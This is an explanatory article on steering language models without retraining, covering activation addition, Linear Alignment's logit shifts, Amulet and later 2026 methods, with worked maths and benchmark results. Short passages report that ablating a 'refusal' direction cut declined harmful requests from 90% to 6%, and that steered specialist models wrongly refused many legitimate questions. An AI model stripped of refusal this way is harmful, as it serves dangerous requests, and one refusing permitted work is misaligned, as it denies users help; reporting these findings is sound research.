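# Linear alignment: steering a language model along a learned direction without retraining

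## What it means to steer a model along a direction

Steering changes how a language model writes while it runs, without changing its weights, the billions of stored numbers that training produces. Suppose someone wants shorter answers. Steering adds a list of numbers that represents "shorter" to the numbers the model computes to produce each next word. The effect ends when the addition stops. They could also ask for short answers in the prompt, or train the model further on short answers, which would alter its weights.

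A preference is any property someone wants in a model's answers, such as being short, formal or suited to a low budget. Most steering methods add the direction for a preference deep inside the model. Linear Alignment, a method from 2024, adds it at the end, to the scores the model gives to possible next words.

### From text to the next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each a number. In an example from Braun (2025), *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, the word "cat" might become token 1777. The model has a table with one row per token, and row 1777 holds a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. One can also picture a vector as an arrow in a space with many dimensions.

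That vector then passes through the layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Every token has its own stream, and attention in each layer copies information from one token's stream to another's, so "bank" gets different numbers next to "river" than next to "loan". A stream holds a few hundred numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. A token's activation at a given layer, written h below, consists of the numbers in its stream at that layer.

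Steering is possible because a model's layers pass information to each other only through the residual stream, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. So if someone adds a vector to the stream halfway through the model, the remaining layers process it along with everything else in the stream.

After the last layer the model has to turn an activation into a choice of token. It holds a second stored vector for every token in its vocabulary, and it scores each token by the dot product of the final activation with that token's vector (multiply the two lists entry by entry and sum). Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, give the resulting rule in one line:

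P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

Here λ(x) is the final activation for the text x, and γ(y) is the stored vector for the token y. The scores λ(x) · γ(y) are the logits. Softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Three candidate tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 would have probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 percent. The software picks a token, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

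### Adding a vector

The basic operation of steering fits on one line:

h′ = h + αv

The vector v is the steering vector. Its direction is where it points, regardless of its length. The strength α is the number that multiplies v before the addition, and a negative α pushes the activation the opposite way. If v has length 1, the absolute value of α is the distance the activation moves. Many papers don't rescale v to length 1, so a strength of 5 may move activations by very different distances in different papers.

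In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They ran the model on the word "weddings" and on a blank prompt, subtracted the second activation from the first, and added the difference while the model continued the sentence "I went up to my friend and said". When they added it at the best layer, more than 90% of the continuations contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it. Another vector, "Love" minus "Hate", turned a continuation of "I hate you because" into a declaration of love. The wedding experiment shows that a model can write readable text from activations that no prompt produced, although topic words are an easy target and counting them is a lenient test.

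At the last layer, ignoring a rescaling step just before the scores, adding αv to the activation changes each token's logit by α times the dot product of v with that token's stored vector. For positive α, logits rise for tokens whose vectors point the same way as v, fall for tokens whose vectors point the other way, and stay the same for tokens whose vectors are at right angles to v. Park and colleagues prove a version of this for whole concepts. For example, adding more of the right male-to-female vector makes "queen" steadily more probable relative to "king", but doesn't change the probability of "king" relative to the French "roi".

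Ideally, steering changes the target property and leaves unrelated properties alone. But *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) points out that the proof covers only the last layer, and most steering happens in the middle of the model. A vector added there passes through many more non-linear steps before it reaches the logits. Its effect on the output depends on the rest of the text, and nobody has a comparable guarantee for it.

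### Activations or logits

The alternative is to shift the logits directly, without changing anything inside the model. In the three-token example above, adding 1 to the second logit makes the first two tokens tie at about 47 percent each and lowers the third to 6 percent. A logit-space direction is a list of such shifts, one for every token in the vocabulary.

Gao, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Alignment*, obtain theirs by comparing the model with itself. In their illustration a user asks for some well-known mathematicians, and the preference prompt is "The user is a child." The model computes its next-token output once with that sentence and once without it. The sentence alone changes the output only slightly, so the method takes the small difference, multiplies it and adds it to the original scores. (The next section gives the derivation.)

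Changing activations requires reading and overwriting numbers in the middle of the computation. Anyone outside the company that made the model can do this only by running open weights on their own hardware. Turner and colleagues' method needs software that keeps the intermediate activations at the chosen layer, which they list as a serious constraint. Shifting logits requires no access to the model's internals, but it does require the full set of next-token scores, with and without the preference prompt, and control over which token comes next. A chat service that returns only finished text, or reveals only the few highest scores, doesn't give enough access.

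### The linear representation hypothesis

Adding a vector for "formal" makes sense only if formality corresponds to something like a direction. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that many concepts do. Lee and colleagues trace the current use of the phrase to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), and found it in 2 new papers that year and 447 in 2025. They also complain that people mean different things by it. The strong version is that all the features a network uses are directions, and the weak version is that some are. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, but almost nothing could refute the weak one, because it allows for features that aren't directions.

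Park and colleagues separate three senses in which a concept can be "linear": examples of the concept all differ along a common line, a simple weighted sum of the activation can measure it, or adding a vector to the activation can change it. The distinction matters for steering because measuring a concept is easier than changing it. A researcher may be able to measure a property in the activations that the model doesn't use when it writes, in which case adding a vector for that property has no effect on the text.

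The best-known exception to the strong version is the days of the week. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the seven days on a circle in calendar order, and the months likewise. No single vector can mean "one day later" on a circle, because the step from Monday to Tuesday points in almost the opposite direction to the step from Thursday to Friday. They add that the circle still lies in a flat, low-dimensional subspace, so the representation remains linear in a looser sense that allows more than one dimension.

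The circle of weekdays seems to behave more like seven separate states than a continuous dial on which a point between Monday and Tuesday might mean Monday night. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved an early-layer activation around the circle at constant speed, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, and found that the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. Mentioning a late hour tilted the activation towards the next day by at most about 6 degrees, roughly as much as mentioning rain did, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart.

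Gupta and colleagues then moved an activation up to halfway to the neighbouring day on the circle, which shifted the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. A move of the same size along a separate early-to-late direction, almost entirely off the circle, shifted the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. So time of day did have a usable direction in this model, but not the one the circle suggested. For steering, this test seems more informative than the circle itself, because a systematic pattern in the activations is a reason to try a direction, but only moving activations along it shows whether it works. Weekdays are a discrete concept, though, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous ones such as colour to later work.

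Preferences like "concise" or "formal" come in degrees, so a line is a more plausible representation for them than for weekdays, but this still needs testing. Braun judges the strong hypothesis almost certainly false for transformers but thinks the weak one is good enough for a useful range of features. There is direct evidence for some of them. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of five models to remove or weaken a single "refusal" direction, and the share of harmful requests the models declined fell from 90% to 6% on average.

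Lee and colleagues propose that any claim of this kind should name its model, layer, feature and dataset. One of their examples shows that the choice of feature alone can determine whether such a claim holds. Researchers trained a small model on move sequences from the board game Othello and tried to read the board from its activations with a weighted sum. Accuracy was only 62% to 75% when they labeled pieces as black or white, as a human would try first, but 99% when they labeled them as the current player's or the opponent's. The activations contained the information in both cases, but the weighted sum could read it accurately only with the second set of labels.

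The "Linear" in Linear Alignment refers to a straight-line approximation in the derivation. The method doesn't assume that a preference has one fixed direction inside the model.

### A short history

The idea goes back to word vectors. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, showed that the vector for "King" minus "Man" plus "Woman" is very close to the vector for "Queen". This arithmetic is less reliable than the famous example suggests. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, solved 75% of such analogies on an earlier test and under 30% on a larger one.

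Turner and colleagues name the Plug and Play Language Model (2020) as a precursor to steering inside a language model. It used a separate classifier for each attribute to adjust the activations during generation. In 2022 Subramani, Suresh and Peters extracted "latent steering vectors" that could make a frozen model reproduce a chosen sentence almost perfectly. Each vector had to be found separately by gradient descent, the step-by-step optimisation used in training. Activation Addition (2023) replaced this search by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for another. Contrastive activation addition (2024) averaged such differences over a dataset of contrast pairs, which are texts that differ in whether they show the preference.

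Linear Alignment, also from 2024, builds instead on contrastive decoding, which improves a strong model's output by contrasting it with a weaker model's. Gao and colleagues wanted a substitute for the costly training on human ratings that makes chat models helpful.

### Three meanings of "transfer across preferences"

People ask whether steering "transfers across preferences", and they can mean at least three things by it.

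- Does the same recipe work for different preferences? Someone who built a good vector for "formal" from contrast pairs might follow the same steps for "humorous" and get nothing useful.
- Does a stored direction keep working in new prompts and tasks? A "formal" vector estimated from emails may or may not make a story or a medical answer more formal.
- Does one user's direction suit another user? Two people can both ask for "concise" when one wants fewer words and the other wants no background explanation.

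Successful steering for a new preference, a new task or a new user is weak evidence that steering will work for the other two. In Lee and colleagues' terms, a new preference changes the feature, and a new task changes the dataset. A new user is harder to classify because the feature may change while its name stays the same.

The questions also don't apply equally to every method. A steering vector is stored, so one can test whether it still works on a new task or for a new person. Linear Alignment stores no direction. It recomputes the shift at every token from the current text and preference prompt, and for a new user someone writes a new description. Its results can therefore help show whether one procedure works for many preferences, but not whether a saved direction still works for a new task or user.

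## Shifting the output scores: the Linear Alignment algorithm

Linear Alignment has the same goal as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers and a second model learns to predict their choices. The language model is then trained to give answers that this second model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Gao and colleagues keep the goal and the penalty but skip the training. For each next token, they estimate the logits that the model would have produced after RLHF, using only the original model's output.

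### The best step within a fixed distance

Write μ₀ for the logits the unchanged model computes for the next token, and μ for the logits after steering. Suppose a function Q(μ) gave the value of any such output, meaning how well the answer would satisfy the preference if the model used μ. The task is to make Q as large as possible while staying within a distance r of the original logits:

maximise Q(μ) subject to ‖μ − μ₀‖ ≤ r

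The double bars mean the ordinary length of a vector (square every entry, add them up, take the square root). Nobody knows Q exactly, so Gao and colleagues replace it with a straight-line approximation around the original logits:

Q(μ) ≈ Q(μ₀) + g · (μ − μ₀)

Here g is the gradient of Q at μ₀. It has one entry per token in the vocabulary, which measures how fast the value rises as that token's logit rises. Q(μ₀) is a constant, so only the dot product matters. For a step of a given length, the dot product is largest when the step points the same way as g. A straight line never levels off either, so the best step uses the whole distance allowed:

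μ* = μ₀ + r · g / ‖g‖

Dividing g by its own length leaves a vector of length 1, and multiplying by r makes the step exactly r long.

The paper reaches this result by a longer route, and the version it prints (equation 10) has a mistake. Gao and colleagues limit the distance indirectly. They assume that new logits follow a probability distribution centred on the old ones, and they require the new logits to be probable enough under it. The distribution has a general exponent p, and p = 2 makes it a bell curve. In that case their own constraint (equation 18) becomes

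‖μ − μ₀‖² = (δ − log Z) / φ

where δ is the limit, φ sets how narrow the bell curve is and Z is the constant that makes its probabilities sum to 1. So r should be √((δ − log Z)/φ). Equation 10 instead multiplies the unit gradient by √(φ/(δ − log Z)), which is 1/r. If φ is 1 and δ − log Z is 9, the constraint allows a step of 3 and the printed formula gives a step of one third. Loosening the limit would also make the step shorter, which can't be right. The slip seems to come in the last line of the derivation, because putting their equation 19 into their equation 17 gives the correct factor.

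This means that the derivation gives only the direction of the step, and its length has to be found by trial and error. That does no harm in practice, because nobody measures φ or δ for a real model, and Gao and colleagues set the length by hand. In their tests on personal preferences, accuracy rose until a setting of about 3 and then changed little up to 8.

### The assumption about the gradient

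In RLHF, information about g would come from human ratings. Gao and colleagues have no ratings, so they define g. Their definition is the model's output under the wanted preference prompt, minus its average output under all the preferences a user might have. They then treat that average as the model's output with no preference prompt at all, which leaves

g = output with the preference prompt − output without it

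The whole method depends on this definition, and no theorem connects the difference between two prompts to what people would rate highly. The definition is reasonable if the model understands the prompt and already changes its output in the right direction, only too little, but not if the model misreads the prompt. For example, if a model responds to "be concise" mostly by opening with "Sure, here's a concise answer", amplifying the difference would make that opening more likely and might not shorten anything.

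If leaving out the prompt amounts to averaging over prompts, then by Bayes' rule the change in a token's log-probability equals the amount by which that token raises the log-probability that the prompt was there. Steering along the difference therefore favours tokens that are strong evidence of the prompt, which aren't always the tokens that best satisfy the preference. For example, the children's answer that Gao and colleagues use as an illustration contains "(giggles)", which is good evidence that the writer is addressing a child but adds little to a list of mathematicians for children.

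The averaging step is also questionable for chat models. Without a preference prompt, a chat model writes in the default style it learned in training, which may be far from an average over everyone's preferences. The paper also defines Q to include rewards from the rest of the answer, whereas the difference covers only the next token.

### One token at a time

The algorithm repeats five steps for every token of the answer.

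1. Run the model on the conversation so far, and run it again with the preference prompt in front.
2. Subtract the first set of logits from the second, and divide the difference by its length.
3. Multiply the result by the chosen step and add it to the logits from the run without the prompt.
4. Turn the new logits into probabilities and pick a token as usual.
5. Append that token to both texts and start again, until the model produces its end-of-answer token.

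Both runs always continue the same steered answer, so the preference prompt is the only difference between their inputs.

The three-token example from the previous section, with base logits of 2, 1 and 0, shows the size of the effect. Suppose a preference prompt changes the logits to 1.8, 1.4 and 0.1. The difference has length 0.46, and the step is 3.

| | First token | Second token | Third token |
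|---|---|---|---|
| Logits without the prompt | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Logits with the prompt | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Difference | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Difference rescaled to length 3 | −1.31 | 2.62 | 0.65 |
| Steered logits | 0.69 | 3.62 | 0.65 |
| Probability without the prompt | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Probability with the prompt | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Probability with steering | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The prompt alone raises the second token's probability from 0.24 to 0.36, and steering raises it to 0.90. The straight-line approximation is accurate only for small steps, and this step is not small.

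The three-token example makes the effect look stronger than it would be in a real model. Vicuna and Mistral, the models in the main tests, have vocabularies of 32,000 tokens, and a step of length 3 spread evenly over all of them would move each logit by less than 0.02. Real differences aren't even, so the effect depends on how much of the step goes to the few tokens that have a realistic chance of coming next. If the prompt moved every logit up or down by 0.1, the raw difference would have a length of about 18, and rescaling it to 3 would leave a sixth of the prompt's effect. Steering would then be weaker than using the prompt, which makes the best setting of about 3 hard to interpret. Gao and colleagues label this setting a "ratio" in their plot, so it may multiply the raw difference and not the rescaled one.

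Rescaling causes a second problem, because it shifts the logits as much for a tiny difference as for a large one. Suppose the prompt had changed the three logits by only −0.002, 0.004 and 0.001. The prompt would raise the second token's probability from 0.245 to 0.246, but steering would still raise it to 0.90. Such tiny differences are probably common, because halfway through a name or a number, the preference has almost no bearing on the next token and any difference is mostly noise.

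The fixed length of the step limits the damage. A step of length 3 can change the gap between two logits by at most 3√2, or about 4.2, so a token that is more than 70 times as probable as another remains more probable after the step. The risk is greatest where the model gives several tokens similar probabilities and the preference is irrelevant to the choice between them, such as a choice between two dates.

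Using raw logits also has a quirk: adding a constant to every prompted logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but can change the length of the difference. If the prompted logits in the table were 2.8, 2.4 and 1.1, the probabilities would be the same as before, but the rescaled step would raise the second token to only 0.43 instead of 0.90. Several later methods avoid this by working with log-probabilities.

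### The 2024 tests on helpfulness and harmlessness

Gao and colleagues tested the method on Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, two open chat models of about 7 billion parameters. Both had been trained on example answers but not with RLHF. The preference prompt contained general instructions for good behaviour, such as avoiding factual errors, refusing dangerous requests with an explanation and adding useful background.

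The comparison methods used a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness from the AI company Anthropic, with 161,000 training examples. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is the standard training algorithm for RLHF. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Best-of-n samples n answers from the unchanged model and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, once in each order. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that Linear Alignment won, tied and lost.

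| Opponent | Vicuna-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model | 41 / 40 / 19 | 33 / 47 / 20 |
| DPO | 39 / 39 / 22 | 38 / 45 / 17 |
| Best-of-16 | 34 / 35 / 31 | 32 / 41 / 27 |
| Best-of-50 | 38 / 24 / 38 | 28 / 48 / 24 |
| PPO | 36 / 38 / 26 | 27 / 48 / 25 |

Linear Alignment beat PPO by ten points on Vicuna and by two on Mistral, and it tied with best-of-50 on Vicuna. Three human evaluators who voted on the same answers gave win rates within four points of GPT-4's.

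The ranking changes when every method faces the same opponent. Against the unsteered Vicuna, best-of-16 won 49% and lost 23%, while Linear Alignment won 41% and lost 19%. On Mistral, PPO did slightly better against the unsteered model than Linear Alignment. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the judge, which they think gives more cautious verdicts when two answers come from different distributions. That may be true, but it would also make small margins weak evidence. The paper's own results vary too. It reports the contest between steered and unsteered Mistral three times, with win rates of 33%, 35% and 37%.

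The trained baselines were probably weak as well. Gao and colleagues remark that the starting models were already better than the open preference data, so PPO and DPO relied on answers worse than the models' own. The preference prompt also summarises answers from GPT-4, the judge, about which style people generally prefer, which may have favoured Linear Alignment. These results show that a 7-billion-parameter model of 2024 could improve on its default answers without training, but they are weak evidence that steering can replace RLHF done well.

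Someone who already has a preference prompt will mainly want to know whether Linear Alignment adds anything to it. The paper tests this indirectly, by comparing both the steered model and the prompted model with the unprompted one. The next table shows wins minus losses for four of Alibaba's Qwen models.

| Model | Steered, wins minus losses | Prompted, wins minus losses | Gain from steering |
|---|---|---|---|
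| Qwen1.5-4B | 26 | 19 | 7 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 14 | 5 | 9 |
| Qwen-14B | 31 | 4 | 27 |
| Qwen-72B | 18 | 1 | 17 |

Prompting helped less as the models grew, and at 72 billion parameters it made almost no difference. The gain from steering was larger in the two big models than in the two small ones, which Gao and colleagues take as a sign that the method scales. But the trend is uneven, and the small models belong to a newer generation than the large ones, so the models differ in more than size. Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model from the makers of Mistral, had a gain of 11. No test compared the steered answers directly with the prompted ones.

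The slowdown looked small. Vicuna dropped from 46 to 42.4 tokens a second and Mistral from 44.9 to 42.5, with up to about 9% more memory. Each token takes about twice the computation, but the two runs fit in one batch, and a graphics processor that serves a single user has capacity to spare. On a busy server that already fills its batches, the time per token should come closer to doubling. *Amulet* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger slowdown on Llama-2-7B, where the released Linear Alignment code took 101 milliseconds per token, compared with 21 for ordinary generation. It attributes this mostly to missing optimisations, such as efficient caching of earlier computations. The measured slowdown therefore ranged from about 5% to nearly fivefold, depending on the model and the software.

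### Amulet: repeating the update

Zhang, Bai and colleagues considered a single linear step too basic to capture a user's preference. Their method, Amulet, treats choosing each token as a small optimisation problem and improves the solution over many rounds. The model still runs only twice per token, because the rounds rework probabilities it has already produced.

Write π₀ for the next-token probabilities without the preference prompt and π₁ for the probabilities with it. The first round starts from π₁. In round t, each token a receives a utility:

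u_t(a) = α (log π_t(a) − log π₀(a))

The utility is high for tokens that the current distribution favours more than the unprompted model does. The next distribution is the one that maximises the total utility of all rounds so far, minus two penalties. The main penalty, with weight λ, is for drifting away from π₁, and the other is for jumping too far from the previous round. Both use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The solution has a closed form, up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1:

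log π_{t+1}(a) = [η Σ u_i(a) + ληt log π₁(a) + log π_t(a)] / (ληt + 1)

The sum runs over rounds 1 to t, and η is a learning rate. Zhang, Bai and colleagues set α and λ to 2 and η to 10.

This looks much more elaborate than Linear Alignment, but most of the machinery cancels. Every term in the bracket is built from log π₀ and the difference log π₁ − log π₀. However many rounds one runs, the result is therefore

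log π₀ + c (log π₁ − log π₀)

and only the number c changes from round to round. It starts at 1, which is plain prompting. With the published settings it reaches about 2 after one update, 4.5 at round 20, 5.6 at round 60 and 6.1 at round 100. One multiplication by 5.6 would give the same output as 60 rounds.

The slow growth of c fits what Zhang, Bai and colleagues observed when they varied the number of rounds. Scores improved a lot over the first 20 rounds and little after that. Most runs scored best between 40 and 80 rounds, and too many rounds made the strength c too high and lowered the scores. They suggest that the method overfits to a utility that only approximates the real preference.

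At these settings, with α and λ both at 2, the penalty for drifting doesn't stop the growth. The value of c keeps rising roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the strength depends on when the iteration stops. If λ were larger than α, c would level off, for example at 2 with α at 1 and λ at 2. The paper proves that the iteration converges, but the proof requires η(λ + 1) to be below 1, and it is 30 at the published settings.

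Amulet still fixes a weakness of Linear Alignment. It multiplies the difference without rescaling it to a fixed length, so a token on which the prompt has no effect is not adjusted. It also uses log-probabilities, which removes the quirk with constants. In the three-token example, c = 5.6 raises the second token to 0.86. Across many models, datasets and preferences, Amulet usually scored higher than Linear Alignment, although its lead depended heavily on the model (a later section gives the scores).

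A fixed multiple of 5.6 pushes the output strongly whenever the prompt has an effect. In one example from Zhang, Bai and colleagues, someone asks how to avoid travel scams, with a preference prompt for a verbose answer. Llama-3.1-8B with Amulet addresses "peripatetic individuals" and describes a task as "unwavelmable", which isn't a word. The opposite failure occurs when the prompt barely changes the output, for instance because the model refuses to answer with or without it. There is then little to amplify, and Zhang, Bai and colleagues advise users to rewrite the prompt.

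### How the 2026 methods set the strength

Several methods from 2026 also adjust the logits by adding a multiple of the change that a prompt causes. Classifier-free guidance, an older and related method from image generation, contrasts the output for a prompt with the output for an empty prompt or a negative one, such as "bad quality". *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the corresponding formula for logits and notes that few systems use it when language models generate text.

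Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, use almost exactly this formula. They contrast a custom system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a chat model) with a default one such as "You are a helpful assistant", and start from the logits of the custom prompt:

steered logits = custom + α (custom − default)

The method involves no rescaling and is not derived from a value function. Its multiple is 1 + α when measured from the default logits, which puts it on the same scale as the others. The three-token example shows how much stronger the earlier two methods are.

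| Method | Multiple of the prompt's effect | Second token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| No preference prompt | 0 | 0.24 |
| Prompt alone | 1 | 0.36 |
| Dong and colleagues, α = 1 | 2 | 0.49 |
| Dong and colleagues, α = 2 | 3 | 0.63 |
| Amulet, 60 rounds | 5.6 | 0.86 |
| Linear Alignment, step 3 | 6.5 | 0.90 |

The multiple for Linear Alignment applies only to this token and would change at the next, because it depends on the length of the difference.

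The results suggest that even a multiple of 3 is often too much. Dong and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions such as length limits and formats. With α = 1, accuracy rose for all five models, by 1 to 8.5 points. With α = 2, four of the five did worse than with no steering. The average gain at α = 1 is about 3 points in the results table but 5.2 in the text.

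Steering helped more when the system prompt went against the model's training. Told to play a student who is bad at maths, Qwen-2.5-14B still got 91% of the problems right under ordinary prompting, but only 31.5% with α = 1 and 11% with α = 2. However, α = 2 also lowered its accuracy when playing a good student, from 92.5% to 75.5%, so part of the drop is probably due to generally worse performance rather than better role-playing.

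Another test asked models to act as specialists, for example in medicine, and refuse questions outside their field. Llama-3.1-8B refused 18% of ordinary off-topic questions without steering and 81% with α = 2. But acceptance of legitimate questions also fell in all five models as α rose, from 99% to 44% in Llama-3.1-8B. These results, from Dong and colleagues' own table, contradict their claim that the models went on accepting legitimate questions.

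In *SDA*, Xia and Deng (2026) try to choose the strength separately for each question. The model first writes an ordinary answer, and GPT-4.1 rates it from 0 to 100. A score of 100 gives an amplifying factor of 0, a score of 50 gives 0.46 and a score of 25 gives 0.91. They multiply the difference between the log-probabilities with and without the instruction by this factor and a constant. They also lower the sampling temperature (which controls how random the choice of token is) at tokens where the instruction changes the distribution a lot. Steering therefore has the most effect where the instruction matters, which is roughly the opposite of rescaling to a fixed length.

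On eight open models, wins minus losses against the unsteered model averaged 61 points for helpfulness, 28 for honesty and 11 for harmlessness. The abstract gives 64 and 30 for the first two, excluding questions where the base model wrote gibberish. The unsteered model never saw the alignment instruction, so some of the gain must come from the instruction alone, and these numbers don't show how much the steering adds. GPT-4.1 judged the final answers, and its ratings had also been used to set the steering strength. The method needs a complete first answer and a call to a stronger model before it can begin, a dependence that Xia and Deng list as a limitation.

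### Other sources for the shift

*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents SWAI, a method that doesn't need a preference prompt. It uses labeled texts instead, such as news articles rewritten for elementary, intermediate and advanced readers. To score a token, SWAI takes the log of the ratio between its odds of appearing in the target class and its odds in the other classes, then divides this log by its standard error so that rare tokens don't get extreme scores. The scores are stored in a table. At each step of generation, SWAI takes the model's 100 most likely tokens, finds the 50 with the highest scores and adds 1.5 to their logits. This makes each of them about 4.5 times as probable relative to the other 50.

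With the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, a judge model recognised the intended reading level in 85% of the steered texts, compared with 37% under prompting and 33% expected from guessing. Prompting is a weak baseline here because a base model hasn't learned to follow instructions. The tests on the table itself are more convincing, and they show that the effect depends on the particular scores, not just on disturbing the logits. Shuffling the scores among the tokens lowered accuracy by 28 to 46 points, and using another class's table for elementary texts lowered their accuracy from 92% to under 10%. Human readers also recognised the intended level in 63% to 78% of cases, depending on the level. As with the other methods, steering works best at an intermediate strength. Adding 1.5 to the logits gave higher accuracy than adding 1, which gave 65%, or adding 2 or more.

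SWAI's table is stored, like a steering vector, so we can test whether a table built from news articles works on emails. But SWAI needs labelled texts for each new preference, whereas Linear Alignment and Amulet need only a one-sentence description of it.

*Preference Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) switches off certain attention heads (the parts of a layer that copy information between tokens) instead of removing the prompt. These heads seem to carry the user's preferences. The shift is the difference between the full model's logits and those of the model without these heads, with both runs seeing the same text. This requires access to the inside of the model, which methods that use only logits don't need. *SyRuP* (2026) keeps the contrast with and without a system prompt but adds a learned reward signal that scores how well the answer follows the prompt. The language model stays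 frozen, but the method now requires training.

### Ranking whole answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, use the same combination of log-probabilities without changing how the model picks tokens. The model writes several answers in the ordinary way, and each answer gets a score, which adds up the following quantity over its tokens (optionally giving later tokens less weight):

(1 − λ) log π₀(a) + λ log π₁(a)

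This is Amulet's formula with λ in place of c. A λ above 1 gives the preference more weight than the model normally would, and the method selects the answer with the highest score. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants enjoyable ways to study maths but dislikes turning it into a game. Some of the sampled answers suggest games anyway, but the highest-scoring one is about studying with others.

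Zhang, Wang and colleagues derive the score by assuming that the prompted model already maximises the sum of two rewards, one for answering the question and one for satisfying the preference. The second reward then accounts for the difference between the prompted and unprompted outputs. This argument is tidier than the straight-line approximation, but it depends on the same assumption as Linear Alignment, that the prompt changes the output in the direction the user wants.

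They rank answers because methods like Linear Alignment and Amulet use a fixed amount of computation per token and can't benefit from more, while ranking can use more by comparing sixty-four answers instead of four. They report that ranking beat both methods on benchmarks of preference-following and role-play. Ranking should also avoid oddities like "unwavelmable", since the model writes every candidate without steering. But it can't help when all the candidates ignore the preference.

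## Estimating a direction inside the model

Linear Alignment needs only a description of the preference, whereas a steering vector must be built in advance by collecting texts that differ in the preference, running the model on them, recording the activations and reducing these to a single vector. Both the choice of texts and the method of reducing the activations affect where the vector points.

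### Multiple-choice pairs

A vector from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" minus "Hate", contains every difference between the two words, relevant or not. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) used hundreds of pairs instead. Each pair consists of two copies of a question with two possible answers, and each copy ends with the letter of a different answer. In one question, the developers would like the model to use more slang and ask whether it consents, and the options are (A) yes and (B) no. The target behaviour is a willingness to be changed, so the copy ending in A shows it and the copy ending in B does not.

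The two copies differ only in that letter, and the activation they record is the one at the letter. The model has read both options by then, so this activation can represent what the letter stands for as well as the letter itself. The steering vector is the average difference over all N pairs:

v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ)

Here h⁺ᵢ is the activation for the target answer in pair i, and h⁻ᵢ is the activation for the opposite answer. Panickssery and colleagues used 290 to 1,000 pairs per behaviour and computed each vector in less than five minutes on one graphics processor. Accidental differences vary from pair to pair and mostly cancel in the average. With 400 independent pairs, this noise is about a twentieth of what it would be with one. Adding more pairs doesn't remove a difference that recurs in every pair.

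If (A) were always the target answer, the vector would contain "A rather than B" along with the behaviour. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) therefore randomises which letter marks the target answer, and does the same for "Yes" and "No". If b is the behaviour's contribution to a difference and ℓ is the letter's, pairs with A as the target give b + ℓ and pairs with B give b − ℓ. Averaging over an even split leaves b, while a 60/40 split in favour of A leaves b + 0.2ℓ.

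Balancing doesn't remove every effect of the letters. Tan and colleagues found that their balanced vectors often worked better when the target answer had a particular letter, and that this letter differed between datasets.

Panickssery and colleagues also checked whether the activations represented the behaviour by plotting them in two dimensions. The points always separated by answer letter. In a useful dataset they also separated by behaviour, typically from about a third of the way through the layers. For refusal in Llama 2 7B Chat, the separation by behaviour was visible at layer 10 but not at layer 9.

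A drawback of the multiple-choice format is that the model never writes anything. In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 2 whether to report a hoard of buried gold, appended the letter for secretly keeping it, and let the model continue with the wealth-seeking vector added. The model went on to recommend honesty, so in that case the activation at the letter evidently didn't determine the text that followed. The format also suits style poorly, because choosing a formal answer from a list is different from writing one.

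### Free answers under opposing instructions

The four-step persona vectors pipeline (Chen et al., 2025) records activations while the model writes. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) applied it to 36 writing preferences, including formal tone, emojis and rhyme.

1. A strong model (here Claude 3.7 Sonnet) writes instructions to show the preference, instructions to avoid it, and neutral questions such as "What makes a good cup of coffee?"
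2. The model that will be steered answers the questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. A judge model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for the preference. Answers written to show it stay in if they score above 50, and answers written to avoid it stay in if they score below 50.
4. The vector is the average activation over the tokens of the first group minus the average over the second.

The filter removes answers in which the model ignored its instruction, because they would shrink the difference. It is loose, since scores of 51 and 49 both pass. *Persona Matters* (2026) also requires a coherence score of at least 50. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) keeps only questions for which both answers pass, so that the two groups cover the same questions.

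The first step may not need a very strong model. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that vectors for Llama-3-8B remained effective when small open models wrote the contrasting prompts.

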